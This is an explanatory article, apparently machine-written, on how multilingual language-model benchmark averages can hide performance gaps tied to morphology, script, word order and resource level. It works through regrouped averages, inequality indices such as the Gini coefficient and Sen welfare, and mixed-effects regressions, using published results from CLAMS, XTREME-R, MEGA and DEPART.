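# Breaking Down Multilingual Benchmark Results by Morphology, Script and Word Order

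## Morphology, script, word order and the multilingual average

Multilingual benchmarks test a language model on the same kind of task in several languages. Developers usually summarize the results with a language average, the unweighted mean of the per-language scores. But languages differ in word structure, script and word order, and a model can do well on one kind of language and badly on another without this being visible in the average. The remedy is disaggregated reporting, or publishing scores for each language or group of languages, with their uncertainty, beside the average or in place of it.

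A small grammar test illustrates the arithmetic. Mueller, Nicolai and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Evaluation of Word Prediction Models*, introduced CLAMS, a set of sentence pairs in which the verb agrees with its subject in one sentence and fails to in the other. They ran it on multilingual BERT, a model that Google released in 2018. On the easiest items, such as "the author laughs" against "the author laugh", guessing would give 0.50. The model's scores were these:

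| Language | Script | Accuracy | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 1.00 | 80 |
| French | Latin | 1.00 | 40 |
| German | Latin | 0.95 | 100 |
| Hebrew | Hebrew | 0.70 | 20 |
| Russian | Cyrillic | 0.65 | 80 |

The language average is 0.86, but the model handles agreement much better in the three Latin-script languages, which average 0.98, than in the other two, which average 0.68, closer to guessing than to the Latin-script figure. Both figures are group averages, each the mean over languages that share a property. Averaging the two groups with equal weight gives 0.83, because the three Latin-script languages no longer count for more than the other two.

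Five languages are too few to show whether script explains the differences in accuracy. Hebrew and Russian also inflect their words more than English does, and the model was probably trained on less text in them. Mueller and colleagues suspect a mixture of causes: all the languages share one vocabulary of 110,000 entries, and most of the training text is likely in Latin script. The samples are also small, because the researchers had to skip every pair whose verb was missing from the model's vocabulary. Hebrew had 20 pairs left, so its accuracy of 0.70 means 14 right answers. Even if we treat the pairs as independent, a 95% confidence interval for Hebrew runs from about 0.48 to 0.85, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing.

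### How languages build words

A morpheme is the smallest piece of a word that carries meaning. Linguists sort languages into coarse morphological types by how they put these pieces together. The phrase "from the houses" brings out the contrast:

| Language | Form | Pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish | *evlerden* | *ev* "house" + *-ler* plural + *-den* "from" |
| English | *from the houses* | *from* + *the* + *house* + *-s* plural |
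| Mandarin Chinese | *cóng fángzi lǐ* | *cóng* "from" + *fángzi* "house" + *lǐ* "inside" |

Turkish is agglutinative, meaning that it chains affixes that each carry one meaning. Mandarin is isolating. It has few affixes, and nothing in the phrase above shows whether there is one house or several. In a fusional language, one affix carries several meanings. In the Russian word *knigu*, *knig-* means "book" and *-u* marks the word as both singular and the direct object. English usually counts as fusional because of endings like the *-s* of *eats* (third person, singular, present), although its plural *-s* separates from a noun about as cleanly as the Turkish *-ler*. Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, rely on the fusional–agglutinative split but warn that it is very coarse. The properties are gradient, and one language can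 have both.

Hebrew and Arabic fit none of the three classes well. Arabic makes *kataba* "he wrote" and *kātib* "writer" by setting different vowels around the consonants k-t-b, so there is often no place to cut off an affix. *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages* (Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor, 2025) collected words with clear morpheme boundaries from annotated corpora, but found too few usable examples in every Semitic language.

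Agglutinative morphology could make a language harder for a model because it multiplies word forms. A single Turkish root may have millions, according to an estimate that Arnett and Bergen cite, and most of those forms will be rare or absent in any training text. It is also reasonable to expect the opposite, since affixes with one meaning each are easy to interpret, and children learn such systems early.

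### Scripts and bytes

In *A Bit of a Problem*, Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024) distinguish four kinds of script. An alphabet, such as Latin, Greek or Cyrillic, has a symbol for each consonant and vowel. An abjad, such as the Arabic or Hebrew script, often omits the vowels. An abugida, such as the Devanagari script used for Hindi, has symbols for consonant–vowel sequences. A logography has symbols that represent meaning as well as sound, and Chinese characters are the only one still in use.

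Computers store most of this text in UTF-8, which uses one to four bytes per character. Unaccented Latin letters take one byte each, and characters in every non-Latin script take two or more. The English word *house* therefore takes five bytes. Its Russian equivalent, дом, takes six bytes for three letters, and the Chinese 房子 takes six for two characters.

As the Chinese case suggests, a script that uses more bytes per character may need fewer characters. Arnett and colleagues measured the net effect on parallel text (the same sentences in translation). They define the byte premium as the number of bytes a language needs for some content, divided by the number a reference language, here English, needs for the same content. The premium is 1.04 for Turkish, 1.36 for Hebrew, 1.82 for Russian, 2.37 for Hindi and 5.10 for Burmese. Hebrew letters take two bytes each, but leaving out vowels offsets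 much of the increase. Kanuri, a West African language written in two scripts, allows a very direct comparison, with a premium of 1.18 in Latin letters and 2.50 in Arabic ones.

Georgian has a premium of 4.34, so a gigabyte of Georgian holds only about as much content as 230 megabytes of English. Developers who report equal gigabytes of training data for two languages may therefore have given their model much more content in one than in the other.

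### Word order

English is a subject-verb-object (SVO) language. In *The dog chased the cat*, the verb comes between the subject and the object. Japanese puts the verb last (SOV), as in *John ga tegami o yonda*, literally "John [subject] letter [object] read". Dryer, in *Order of Subject, Object and Verb*, classifies 1,376 languages and finds 564 with SOV as the dominant order and 488 with SVO. Another 120 put the verb first, and only 15 put the object first. The remaining 189 have no dominant order.

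Some languages allow all six orders of subject, verb and object. In Russian, *Ivan chitaet knigu* and *Knigu chitaet Ivan* both mean "Ivan is reading a book", because the case ending *-u* marks the object wherever it stands. Dryer classifies Russian as SVO, its most common order, and considers it misleading to call such word order "free", as linguists sometimes do, because context often governs the choice. Dryer classifies German as having no dominant order, since it uses SVO in some sentences (*Der Lehrer trinkt das Wasser*, "The teacher drinks the water") but SOV with an auxiliary verb (*Der Lehrer hat das Wasser getrunken*, literally "The teacher has the water drunk").

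Word-order labels leave out a lot of information. Russian and English are both labelled SVO, although swapping the positions of the subject and object changes who did what to whom in English but not in Russian. The label doesn't explain the CLAMS scores either, since the lowest-scoring language has the same label as English. Dryer also points out that clauses with two full nouns are not especially common in speech, and prefers to ask two simpler questions, whether the object follows the verb and whether the subject precedes it.

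### Databases of language structure

Linguists call properties like these typological features. Anyone grouping a hundred languages by them will probably use a database rather than read a grammar of each language.

The World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS), which includes Dryer's chapter, is the oldest of the three in common use. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen and colleagues, 2026) counts 192 features, 2,660 languages and 76,475 data points in it. A complete table would have 510,720 entries, so about 15% are filled. Coverage is much better in a sample of 100 languages that the WALS editors chose for diversity, where each language has values for 95 to 159 features.

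Grambank is newer than WALS and more complete. *Grambank reveals the importance of genealogical constraints on linguistic diversity* (Skirgård, Haynie and colleagues, 2023) describes 2,467 language varieties and 195 features, with 24% of the entries missing, compared with 84% in WALS. Grambank has fewer gaps because its coders take one language at a time and answer as much of the questionnaire as its published grammars allow, whereas WALS is closer to an anthology of separate features.

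Language model researchers often use URIEL, which merges several sources into one vector per language, and its query tool lang2vec, which returns distances between languages. URIEL needs the most caution. Khan, Shipton and colleagues (2024) tried to repair it in *URIEL+*. In the original, 31% of the languages with distances had no typological data, and URIEL used undocumented default values instead. *A Reproducibility Study on Quantifying Language Similarity* (2024) likewise found many vectors completely empty. The syntactic distance between Croatian and Serbian, whose grammars are nearly identical, was 0.71, larger than the 0.46 between English and French. The new version puts Croatian and Serbian at zero, but 87% of its values are still missing even with all its sources merged, so users who want distances for every language must choose an algorithm to fill the gaps. The original URIEL also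 had no category for morphological features, so a study that uses the old vectors to control for "typological distance" has probably done little to control for morphology.

### Tokens, fertility and perplexity

Before a model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Strings that were frequent in the text used to build the vocabulary become single tokens. The tokenizer splits rarer strings into smaller pieces, down to individual bytes for scripts that the vocabulary barely covers. The word *books* might be a single token, or split into *book* + *s* or *boo* + *ks*.

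Fertility is the average number of tokens per word. A tokenizer that turns 100 words into 140 tokens has a fertility of 1.4. *Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) found roughly that fertility for English with almost all of the nine models it tested. Maltese had a fertility of about 3.0. The gaps are wider outside Europe. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) found that GPT-5's tokenizer produces 7.4 times as many tokens per word in Amharic, which uses the Ethiopic script, as in English.

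Fertility is hard to compare across languages because the unit counted as a word varies. Chinese and Thai writers do not put spaces between words. *One Script Instead of Hundreds?* (2026) therefore divides by characters for Chinese and Japanese, but by strings between spaces for Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Vietnamese, even though Vietnamese spaces separate syllables. In *Tokka-Bench*, Gubler (2026) counts characters for Thai as well and gets 0.37 with the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 3, while the English figure for OpenAI's gpt-oss is 1.3. Gubler warns that such values are not comparable, so these figures do not show that Thai is better served than English.

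Counting tokens per space-separated word does not give a fair comparison of fertility across languages. If a tokenizer cuts *evlerden* into three tokens and *from the houses* into three, the model processes the same number of tokens in both languages, but fertility is 3.0 for the Turkish and 1.0 for the English. Agglutinative languages have high fertility partly because their words are long. Comparing total tokens over parallel text is fairer.

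Perplexity has a related flaw. It measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and lower is better. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Now take a word to which two models both assign a probability of 0.01. If one tokenizer keeps the word whole, its perplexity is 100. If the other cuts it into two tokens with a probability of 0.1 each, the perplexity is 10, although the models predict the word equally well.

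Mueller and colleagues trained separate models of an older design on about 80 million words of Wikipedia per language, and measured a perplexity of 57.90 for English and 35.09 for Russian. The lower figure doesn't show that Russian is easier, because each model's vocabulary contained only the 50,000 most common words and a placeholder replaced every other word. Russian has more word forms, so more of its words probably became placeholders, which are easy to predict.

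### Why the causes are hard to separate

Resource level, the amount of text and annotated data that exists for a language, varies far more than any of the quantities above. Arnett and Bergen compare models trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens, and label these sizes from low-resource to high-resource. The amount of public web text varies even more, by a factor of about 10,000, across the 30 mostly European languages in which Hakimov and colleagues had models play dialogue games. It had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the scores of open-weight models, but only 0.03 and 0.06 with those of the two commercial systems, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8. The amount of web text is only a proxy for a model's training data, and it may be a poor one for models whose training data is undisclosed.

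Rich morphology, non-Latin script and scarce data often occur together, which is the main difficulty in separating their effects. Arnett and Bergen note that the well-resourced languages of Western Europe tend to have simpler morphology, while many morphologically rich languages have little data. Such languages also use non-Latin scripts more often, and the byte premiums of those scripts shrink the data further. Resource level is therefore a confounder, a factor that varies along with the property under study and may be the real cause of a gap. Ancestry also overlaps with morphology, since every fusional language in Arnett and Bergen's sample of 22 is Indo-European.

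A different choice of languages can even reverse the result. Among Hakimov and colleagues' 30 languages, the six with non-Latin scripts average 57.1 points out of 100 across all models, and the 24 with Latin script average 54.5. The non-Latin group includes Russian and Chinese, which have plenty of text, while the two weakest languages, Irish and Maltese, use the Latin alphabet and have very little. The difference is therefore poor evidence that the Latin alphabet hurts a model, and the CLAMS gap is suspect for the same reason.

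Some researchers address the problem by recomputing published averages by language type, or by fitting statistical models that estimate the effect of one property while holding others fixed. Others write tests specifically for grammar or inflected word forms. The most direct approach is to change the script or word order of the test text, or to train new models on controlled amounts of data.

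## Recomputing published benchmark averages by language type

Anyone with a table of per-language scores can regroup them by language type without running a model again. Suppose a benchmark covers n languages and a model scores s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_n. The language average is

A = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_n) / n

Now sort the languages into k groups by a typological feature. Group g contains n_g languages and has the group average m_g. The average of the group averages is

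B = (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_k) / k

The language average has an equivalent form that uses the same group averages:

A = (n₁m₁ + n₂m₂ + … + n_k m_k) / n

A weights each group by its number of languages, while B weights all groups equally. The two are equal if all groups have the same size or the same average. They differ when one type dominates the sample and the model does much better or worse on the other types. For example, if nine suffixing languages score 80 and one prefixing language scores 40, A is 76 and B is 60.

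A describes performance on a typical language in the sample, and B describes performance on a typical group, so neither is the true average. B is less precise when some groups are small. In the example, the prefixing language has a tenth of the weight in A and half the weight in B, so any error in its score affects B more. If every score has an independent standard error of 3 points, the standard error of A is 0.9 points and that of B is 1.6.

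### How diverse the samples are

Even some papers that claim to cover diverse languages use skewed samples. In *What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?*, Ploeger, Poelman and colleagues (2024) searched the titles and abstracts of about 153,000 papers on natural language processing (NLP) and machine learning for phrases like "typologically diverse languages". The search returned 194 papers, of which 110 claimed to use typologically diverse languages. The median paper used 11 languages. One used 90, and four did not name their languages. English, German, Russian and Finnish were used most often, and no language of the Americas appeared in more than ten papers.

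The papers had no shared definition of the term, and many gave no justification. Of those that gave a reason, some counted language families and others chose languages by a few typological features, but most described the diversity of their languages only after choosing them.

Ploeger and colleagues therefore measured diversity themselves in two ways. The first is the average syntactic distance between pairs of languages in a sample, using distances from lang2vec. The least diverse sample by this measure consisted of English, French and Spanish, and the most diverse of North Sámi, Galician and Kazakh. Gaps in URIEL affect these distances, although the researchers left out languages with less than 5% coverage. The second measure uses Grambank. For each feature, the researchers calculated the share of possible values found in at least one language in the sample, then averaged these shares over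 all features. The typical paper covered about 73% of the values.

Coverage rose with the number of languages but flattened at about 40. Researchers tend to add languages that already have datasets, and these are often similar to the languages already included. The 25 languages in MKQA, a question-answering dataset, include six Germanic ones (Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, English, German and Dutch). A follow-up by Ploeger et al. (2024), *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages*, uses measures of this kind to compare methods of choosing languages.

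XTREME-R, a popular 2021 benchmark with ten tasks and 50 languages, covers 92% of Grambank's feature values, one of the highest figures in the survey. It could still be skewed toward some of those values, because a value counts as covered even if only one language has it.

### XTREME-R by prefixes and suffixes

Ploeger and colleagues recomputed the published XTREME-R averages to see how much a skew can matter. They grouped the languages by a WALS feature that records whether a language inflects words mainly with prefixes, mainly with suffixes, with both equally, or hardly at all. Most of the languages in every task are strongly suffixing, and none is strongly prefixing.

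The scores come from three older models, multilingual BERT (mBERT), XLM-R from Facebook and mT5 from Google, all far weaker than current systems. They learned most of these tasks from English examples only, so the scores partly measure how well a skill transfers from English. The size of the changes is therefore a poor guide to today's models, though the arithmetic is the same for any model.

XNLI, one of the ten tasks, asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The scores of mBERT in its 15 languages break down like this:

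| Type of inflection | Languages | Group average | Weight of each language in A | Weight of each language in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly suffixing | 12 | 68.60 | 1/15 | 1/36 |
| Little affixing | 2 | 62.60 | 1/15 | 1/6 |
| Weakly prefixing | 1 | 49.30 | 1/15 | 1/3 |

The language average is

A = (12 × 68.60 + 2 × 62.60 + 49.30) / 15 = 66.51

and the average of the group averages is

B = (68.60 + 62.60 + 49.30) / 3 = 60.17

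The model loses more than six points although none of its answers has changed.

Ploeger and colleagues did the same for 25 combinations of task and model, and in an appendix they repeated the exercise with Dryer's classification of word order. A selection shows how much the result varies:

| Task | Model | Language average | Change when grouped by affixing | Change when grouped by word order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
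| Tatoeba (finding translations) | XLM-R | 77.29 | −12.36 | −4.46 |
| Mewsli-X (linking names to entries) | mBERT | 38.58 | −11.29 | −0.71 |
| XNLI (inference) | mBERT | 66.51 | −6.35 | −0.72 |
| XNLI (inference) | mT5 | 84.85 | −1.92 | −0.14 |
| XCOPA (causes and effects) | XLM-R | 69.22 | −3.28 | −3.06 |
| XQuAD (question answering) | XLM-R | 77.21 | +0.04 | −0.10 |
| TyDiQA (question answering) | mT5 | 81.94 | +1.78 | −0.50 |
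| UD-POS (parts of speech) | XLM-R | 74.96 | −3.84 | +2.50 |

The largest drop is for XLM-R on Tatoeba, from 77.29 to 64.92. Grouping by affixing lowered the average in 21 of the 25 cases, sometimes by very little, and raised it in the other four. Language averages therefore often overstate performance.

The Tatoeba figure needs a small correction. WALS has no value for five of the 41 languages. The printed 64.92 includes these five as a sixth group, although the caption of the published table indicates that the group averages exclude them. Without them, the average of the group averages is 65.16 and the average over the other 36 languages is 79.17, so the like-for-like drop is slightly larger, at 14.0 points.

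### What a group of one language can show

Swahili is the only weakly prefixing language in XNLI, and its low score accounts for most of the fall from 66.51 to 60.17. Without Swahili, the language average is 67.74 and the average of the two remaining groups is 65.60, a difference of about two points. On Tatoeba, two groups contain a single language each, and without those two languages the 14-point drop shrinks to 2.5 points.

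mBERT's low score on the prefixing group could reflect trouble with prefixes or a lack of data, because Swahili, the only language in the group, has much less text and annotated data than most XNLI languages. To separate the two explanations, we would need a prefixing language with plenty of data or several suffixing languages with as little data as Swahili, and preferably both.

Two patterns in the scores give some reason to doubt the prefixing explanation. First, the gap between Swahili and the strongly suffixing languages on XNLI shrinks from 19.3 points for mBERT to 8.9 for XLM-R and 5.0 for mT5. Swahili grammar is the same in all three cases, but the later models learned from far more text. This is weak evidence, since a better model might also handle prefixes better. The second pattern is harder to explain if prefixes are a general problem. On TyDiQA, the weakly prefixing group, again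 a single language, scores 87.20 with mT5, well above the 80.52 of the strongly suffixing languages.

Grouping languages by affixing also does little to separate morphological types. WALS classes both English and Turkish as strongly suffixing, so the averages cannot show whether agglutinative languages do worse than fusional ones.

### The same scores by word order

Grouping by word order lowers the mBERT average on XNLI by only 0.72 points. Swahili is an SVO language, so it now shares a group with eight other languages and no longer counts for a third of the total. Anyone who reports a single "typologically balanced" average should therefore name the feature used for grouping, because a different feature could have given a result six points higher from the same scores.

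The groups are larger here, which makes some comparisons more informative. On Tatoeba, mBERT averages 52.57 in 18 SVO languages and 33.04 in 14 SOV languages. A gap of almost 20 points between groups of this size can't come from one unusual language. It may still come from resource level or script, since the SVO group contains many European languages with plenty of data. With XLM-R, the gap is only 5.7 points.

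Some of the other changes have little to do with word order. The XCOPA average of XLM-R falls by 3.06 points, although its SVO languages average 72.89 and its SOV languages 72.90. The whole drop comes from two languages with no word-order entry in WALS, which the calculation again treats as a group and which average 52.70. In part-of-speech tagging, the average rises because the regrouping gives more weight to four languages with no dominant order, which score 86.97. The regrouping also gave Swahili more weight, but that lowered the average.

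### When regrouping changes the winner

Regrouping can also change which of two systems looks better. Anastasopoulos (2019) shows this in *A note on evaluating multilingual benchmarks* with two dependency parsers, programs that work out which words in a sentence depend on which. The test data are eight treebanks (collections of sentences with their grammatical structure marked), five in Czech, two in Polish and one in North Sámi.

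| Average over | UDify | UDPipe |
|---|---|---|
| 8 treebanks | 88.4 | 87.6 |
| 3 languages | 83.4 | 85.1 |
| 2 language families | 79.3 | 82.5 |

UDify is better at Czech, which supplies most of the treebanks, but UDPipe is better at North Sámi, by 74.5 to 67.1. North Sámi's weight rises from one eighth in the first average to one third in the second and one half in the third. Anastasopoulos chose the treebanks to make the point and had to estimate one of UDPipe's scores, so the table doesn't show which parser is better in general.

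Reversals at the top were smaller in real competitions. In a 2019 contest on morphological analysis, with 107 treebanks in 66 languages, the leading system scored 93.23 and the runner-up 93.19. Averaging by language put the runner-up ahead, by 92.05 to 91.94. In a 2018 parsing contest, the top three stayed the same, but several lower places changed.

Averages by family can also show strengths and weaknesses that the overall ranking hides. Anastasopoulos helped build the system that won a 2019 contest on inflection, the task of producing the correct form of a word. It beat a strong baseline by 58.79 to 54.25 overall, but scored only 32 in seven Uralic languages, against 61.25 for the baseline. It also lost in twelve Turkic languages, but won by a wide margin in Slavic and Romance. Agglutinative morphology alone probably doesn't explain the losses. Uralic and Turkic languages tend to be agglutinative,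 but so is the one Quechuan language in the test, where the winning system scored 92.1 and the baseline 36.7.

Pikuliak and Šimko (2023), in *Average Is Not Enough*, are also skeptical of relying on group averages. The result may depend on whether Indo-European is treated as one group or split into Slavic, Germanic and so on, and a group average can hide variation within the group. They recommend looking at individual languages, and suggest a map that places languages with similar typological features close together.

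Pikuliak and Šimko give the example of a comparison between two methods for finding names in text in 41 languages. One method transfers what a model has learned from several other languages, and the other trains on a small amount of data in the target language. The transfer method has the higher average, 64.5 against 62.1, but more than half the languages are Germanic, Italic or Slavic. On the map, it does better only within a cluster of European languages, and all the non-European languages do better with the other method. The few languages in the cluster that also do better with the other method are Greek, Russian, Macedonian, Bulgarian and Ukrainian, none of which uses the Latin alphabet. Pikuliak and Šimko suspect that script is the reason.

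That reading is plausible because transfer is easier between languages that share letters and words. But Pikuliak and Šimko say they cherry-picked the comparison for its obvious bias and do not expect most papers to look like this. Their map also relies on URIEL, which has gaps.

### Scores that penalize inequality

Some researchers still report a single number, but one that falls when a model serves some languages much worse than others. The simplest is the worst-language score, a model's lowest score in any language. In *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, Choudhury and Deshpande (2021) point out that choosing a model by its average is a utilitarian decision, because ten points gained in English make up for ten points lost in Swahili. They prefer to choose the model with the highest worst-language score, a rule based on the philosopher John Rawls's theory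 of justice.

Their argument for this rule is based on uncertainty as well as fairness. Suppose a developer wants the highest weighted average but doesn't know how much each language will matter to future users. A model's average is lowest when all the weight falls on its worst language. A developer who wants the highest average guaranteed under any weights will therefore maximize the worst-language score.

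The two rules often produce different winners. Choudhury and Deshpande compared four models on nine tasks from XTREME, the predecessor of XTREME-R. XLM-R had the best average on every task, but MMTE, a model that Google derived from a translation system, won on three of them under the worst-language rule. On TyDiQA, XLM-R averaged 65.1 and MMTE only 58.1, but XLM-R's worst-language score was 31.9 and MMTE's was 49.9.

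The rule depends on a single test set, which may be small or faulty. In another of the three tasks, finding names, MMTE won with a worst-language score of 3.9 against 1.3 for XLM-R. Neither model is usable at that level, so the difference is a poor reason to prefer one. Choudhury and Deshpande advise researchers to examine such outliers before applying the rule. Worst-language scores also aren't comparable between benchmarks of different sizes, because adding a language can lower the score but never raise it.

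Other indices use all the scores. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, compares every language with every other:

G = (sum of |sᵢ − sⱼ| over all ordered pairs i, j) / (2n²A)

It is 0 if all languages score the same and approaches 1 if a single language has all the points. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean. *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) applies it after first dividing each score by what models typically achieve on that task in that language. Sen welfare, named after the economist Amartya Sen, combines the level of the scores with their inequality:

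W = A × (1 − G)

Take a model that scores 90, 90 and 50 in three languages. Its mean is 76.7. Of the nine ordered pairs, four differ by 40 points and the others by nothing, so the sum of differences is 160 and G = 160 / (2 × 9 × 76.7) = 0.116. Sen welfare is then 76.7 × 0.884 = 67.8. Here it is beside two models with equal scores in every language:

| Scores | Mean | Worst language | Gini | Coefficient of variation | Sen welfare |
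|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 90, 50 | 76.7 | 50 | 0.116 | 0.25 | 67.8 |
| 75, 75, 75 | 75 | 75 | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| 30, 30, 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The first model has the highest mean, but the second has the highest Sen welfare. The third scores equally badly in every language, yet has a perfect Gini coefficient. Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to the Gini coefficient in *DEPART*. In their results for recent models, Sarvam-30B averages 0.354 on tests of knowledge and understanding and Aya-Expanse-32B averages 0.562, but their Gini coefficients are almost identical, at 0.110 and 0.112. Readers therefore need the mean to interpret a Gini coefficient.

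The Gini coefficient also depends on which score counts as zero. On a task with two possible answers, a model that guesses in one language and is perfect in another will score about 50 and 100, which gives a coefficient of 0.17. If we subtract the 50 points expected from guessing, the scores are 0 and 50 and the coefficient is 0.5. Comparing the coefficients of two tasks makes little sense unless guessing yields the same score on both.

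The treatment of untested languages can matter even more. *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar, 2022) proposed the Gini coefficient as a measure of equity between languages and applied it to English and India's 22 scheduled (officially recognized) languages. The best models had an average coefficient of about 0.77. Khanuja and colleagues compare this with estimates of 0.61 to 0.68 for world income, which makes the models look more unequal than world income.

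Most of that inequality comes from missing test sets. Khanuja and colleagues' inference task had test data in only three of the 23 languages. If a model scored equally well in those three and zero in the other 20, its Gini coefficient would be 20/23, or 0.87, and the best models on that task have coefficients of 0.87 and 0.88. The calculation evidently counts an untested language as zero. This doesn't measure how well the models work in those languages, though it may be a fair way to protest against the lack of test data. When Khanuja and colleagues calculated the coefficient for tested languages alone, their models' averages ranged from 0.035 to 0.101.

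All of these indices depend on how low the low scores are but not on which languages have them, so they would stay the same if Finnish and French swapped scores. A high Gini coefficient is therefore equally compatible with a problem in morphology, script, word order or training data, which is why Uppadhyay and colleagues turn to statistical models.

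## Statistical models of scores across models, tasks and languages

Regrouped averages deal with one property at a time, whereas a regression can include several. A regression is a formula that predicts each score from known facts about it, with coefficients chosen to bring the predictions as close to the data as possible. Multilingual benchmark scores usually need a mixed-effects model, which is a regression for data where each score belongs to several groups at once. Here the groups are the language model, the benchmark and the language.

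### How a mixed-effects model splits a score

Suppose the scores in a table average 60. One language model scores 10 points above average, one benchmark is 5 points easier than average, and Hindi is 8 points harder than average. The simplest formula adds these effects and predicts 60 + 10 + 5 − 8 = 67 for that model on that benchmark in Hindi. If the actual score is 62, the prediction is 5 points too high.

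The error could be noise. But if the model falls about 5 points short in Hindi on every benchmark, there is an interaction between model and language, meaning that the model is worse at Hindi than its general strength and Hindi's general difficulty would suggest. A benchmark can also interact with a language, for example because its Hindi translation is poor, or with a model, for example because the benchmark tests mathematics and the model is especially good at it.

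A mixed-effects regression contains both fixed and random effects. For a fixed effect, such as the difficulty of each benchmark, it estimates every value separately. For a random effect, it treats the values as a sample from a bell curve centred on zero and also estimates the curve's width. Random effects suit languages because the estimate for a language with few scores moves toward zero, and a large deviation in a few scores is often luck. The width of the curve also summarizes the language gap in one number. If the standard deviation is 8 points, about two thirds of languages lie within 8 points of the score expected from the models and benchmarks alone.

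Variance is the square of the standard deviation. The variances of independent parts add up, so researchers can use variance decomposition to calculate what share of the total comes from models, languages and other sources. To find out why some languages are harder, they add features like script or resource level to the formula and see how much the standard deviation among languages falls.

### Correcting averages for uneven coverage

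In *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Hu, Vulić and Korhonen fitted the simplest formula, without interactions, to 1,364 published scores from a 2023 benchmark collection called MEGA. The scores come from 11 datasets and 13 models or model variants, ranging from mBERT to GPT-4:

score = overall mean + language + task + model + noise

Without the last two parts, the formula gives the score of an average model on that task in that language. Hu and colleagues call this the performance potential and divide each actual score by it to get the performance realisation ratio. A ratio of 1.10 means a model scores 10% higher than an average model would.

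The adjustment matters most for languages that appear in few datasets. Haitian Creole appears only in XCOPA, where most models score well, and its plain average of 73.0 ranks 10th among 53 languages. The formula predicts a score of 58.5 on a typical task, which ranks 34th. Burmese drops from 31st to 51st. The adjusted ranking is fairly stable across benchmarks. Its rank correlation with the XTREME-R ranking is 0.87 over the 50 languages that both cover.

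To measure how unevenly a model performs, Hu and colleagues use the coefficient of variation of its ratios:

| Model | Mean ratio | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|
| TULRv6-XXL | 1.35 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4, with test questions translated into English | 1.11 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4 | 1.07 | 0.23 |
| mBERT | 1.04 | 0.19 |
| mT5-Base | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.68 | 0.46 |

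GPT-4 has a higher mean than mBERT, but its ratios vary more. Hu and colleagues conclude that a better model is not necessarily a fairer one. The conclusion is sound as a warning, but this comparison supports it only weakly, because the difference between 0.23 and 0.19 is small and the two models were tested under different conditions. mBERT had extra training on each task, while GPT-4 was given only a few examples in its prompt. Within OpenAI's series, the better models also had ratios that varied less.

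"Fairer" here also means more even relative to each language's potential. If all models are bad at Burmese, its potential is low, and a model that does just as badly gets a ratio of 1. A model with even ratios may therefore still serve Burmese speakers much worse than Dutch speakers. Hu and colleagues defend this as equality of opportunity, given the data that exists, rather than equality of outcome. A more technical problem is that the formula adds effects, while the ratio divides the score by the potential. A model that scores ten points above the potential in every language has a ratio of 1.125 where the potential is 80 and 1.25 where it is 40, so it looks uneven although its advantage is the same.

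### Predicting the language gap from known features

Uppadhyay and colleagues object that such a formula can rank languages by difficulty but cannot explain the ranking, because it contains no language features or interactions. For DEPART, they ran seven open-weight models with about 3.5 to 122 billion parameters: two each from Qwen, Cohere and Sarvam, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Nine benchmarks test understanding, mostly with multiple-choice knowledge questions, and cover 63 languages. Six test reasoning, for example with mathematical word problems and reading comprehension, and cover 62 languages.

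They first checked whether the same languages are hard for different models. Kendall's W measures how similarly the models' scores rank the languages, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). It was 0.31 on XCOPA and between 0.56 and 0.91 on the other 14 benchmarks, so the differences between languages are mostly not noise. They then fitted three regressions of increasing size, separately for understanding and reasoning.

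The first has the same parts as the formula of Hu and colleagues, but treats languages as a random effect:

score = μ + τ_t + α_ℓ + u_m + ε

Here μ is the overall mean, τ_t the effect of benchmark t, α_ℓ the effect of language ℓ, u_m the effect of model m, and ε the noise. The standard deviation of α_ℓ, which measures the language gap before any attempt to explain it, is 7.8 points for understanding and 8.8 for reasoning.

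The second regression adds features of the languages: resource level on a five-step scale, script, language family, and syntactic, phonological and geographic distance from English. These predict much of each language's deviation, and the standard deviation of what remains is 3.5 points for understanding and 2.1 for reasoning. The share of variance explained is

R² = 1 − (remaining standard deviation / original standard deviation)²

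For understanding, this gives 1 − (3.5 / 7.8)² = 0.80. Uppadhyay and colleagues report 79% rather than 80% because they average over many plausible values of both standard deviations. Their 90% interval runs from 57% to 93%. For reasoning, they report 92%, with an interval from 73% to 99%. Because variances are squares, these percentages make the improvement look larger than it is in points. The typical deviation in understanding falls by just over half, from 7.8 to 3.5 points.

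The third regression adds interactions and two features that depend on both the model and the language, fertility and internal similarity to English. It divides the remaining variance as follows:

| Source of variation | Understanding: share | Understanding: typical size | Reasoning: share | Reasoning: typical size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 66.7% | 14.9 points | 12.7% | 5.7 points |
| Benchmark × model | 13.6% | 6.1 | 46.3% | 11.9 |
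| Effect of fertility, by model | 1.4% | 1.5 | 12.1% | 5.8 |
| Model × language | 6.9% | 4.4 | 9.4% | 5.3 |
| Benchmark × language | 3.6% | 3.1 | 4.3% | 3.6 |
| Language (remainder) | 1.5% | 1.7 | 1.4% | 1.8 |
| Noise | 6.3% | 4.2 | 13.8% | 6.5 |

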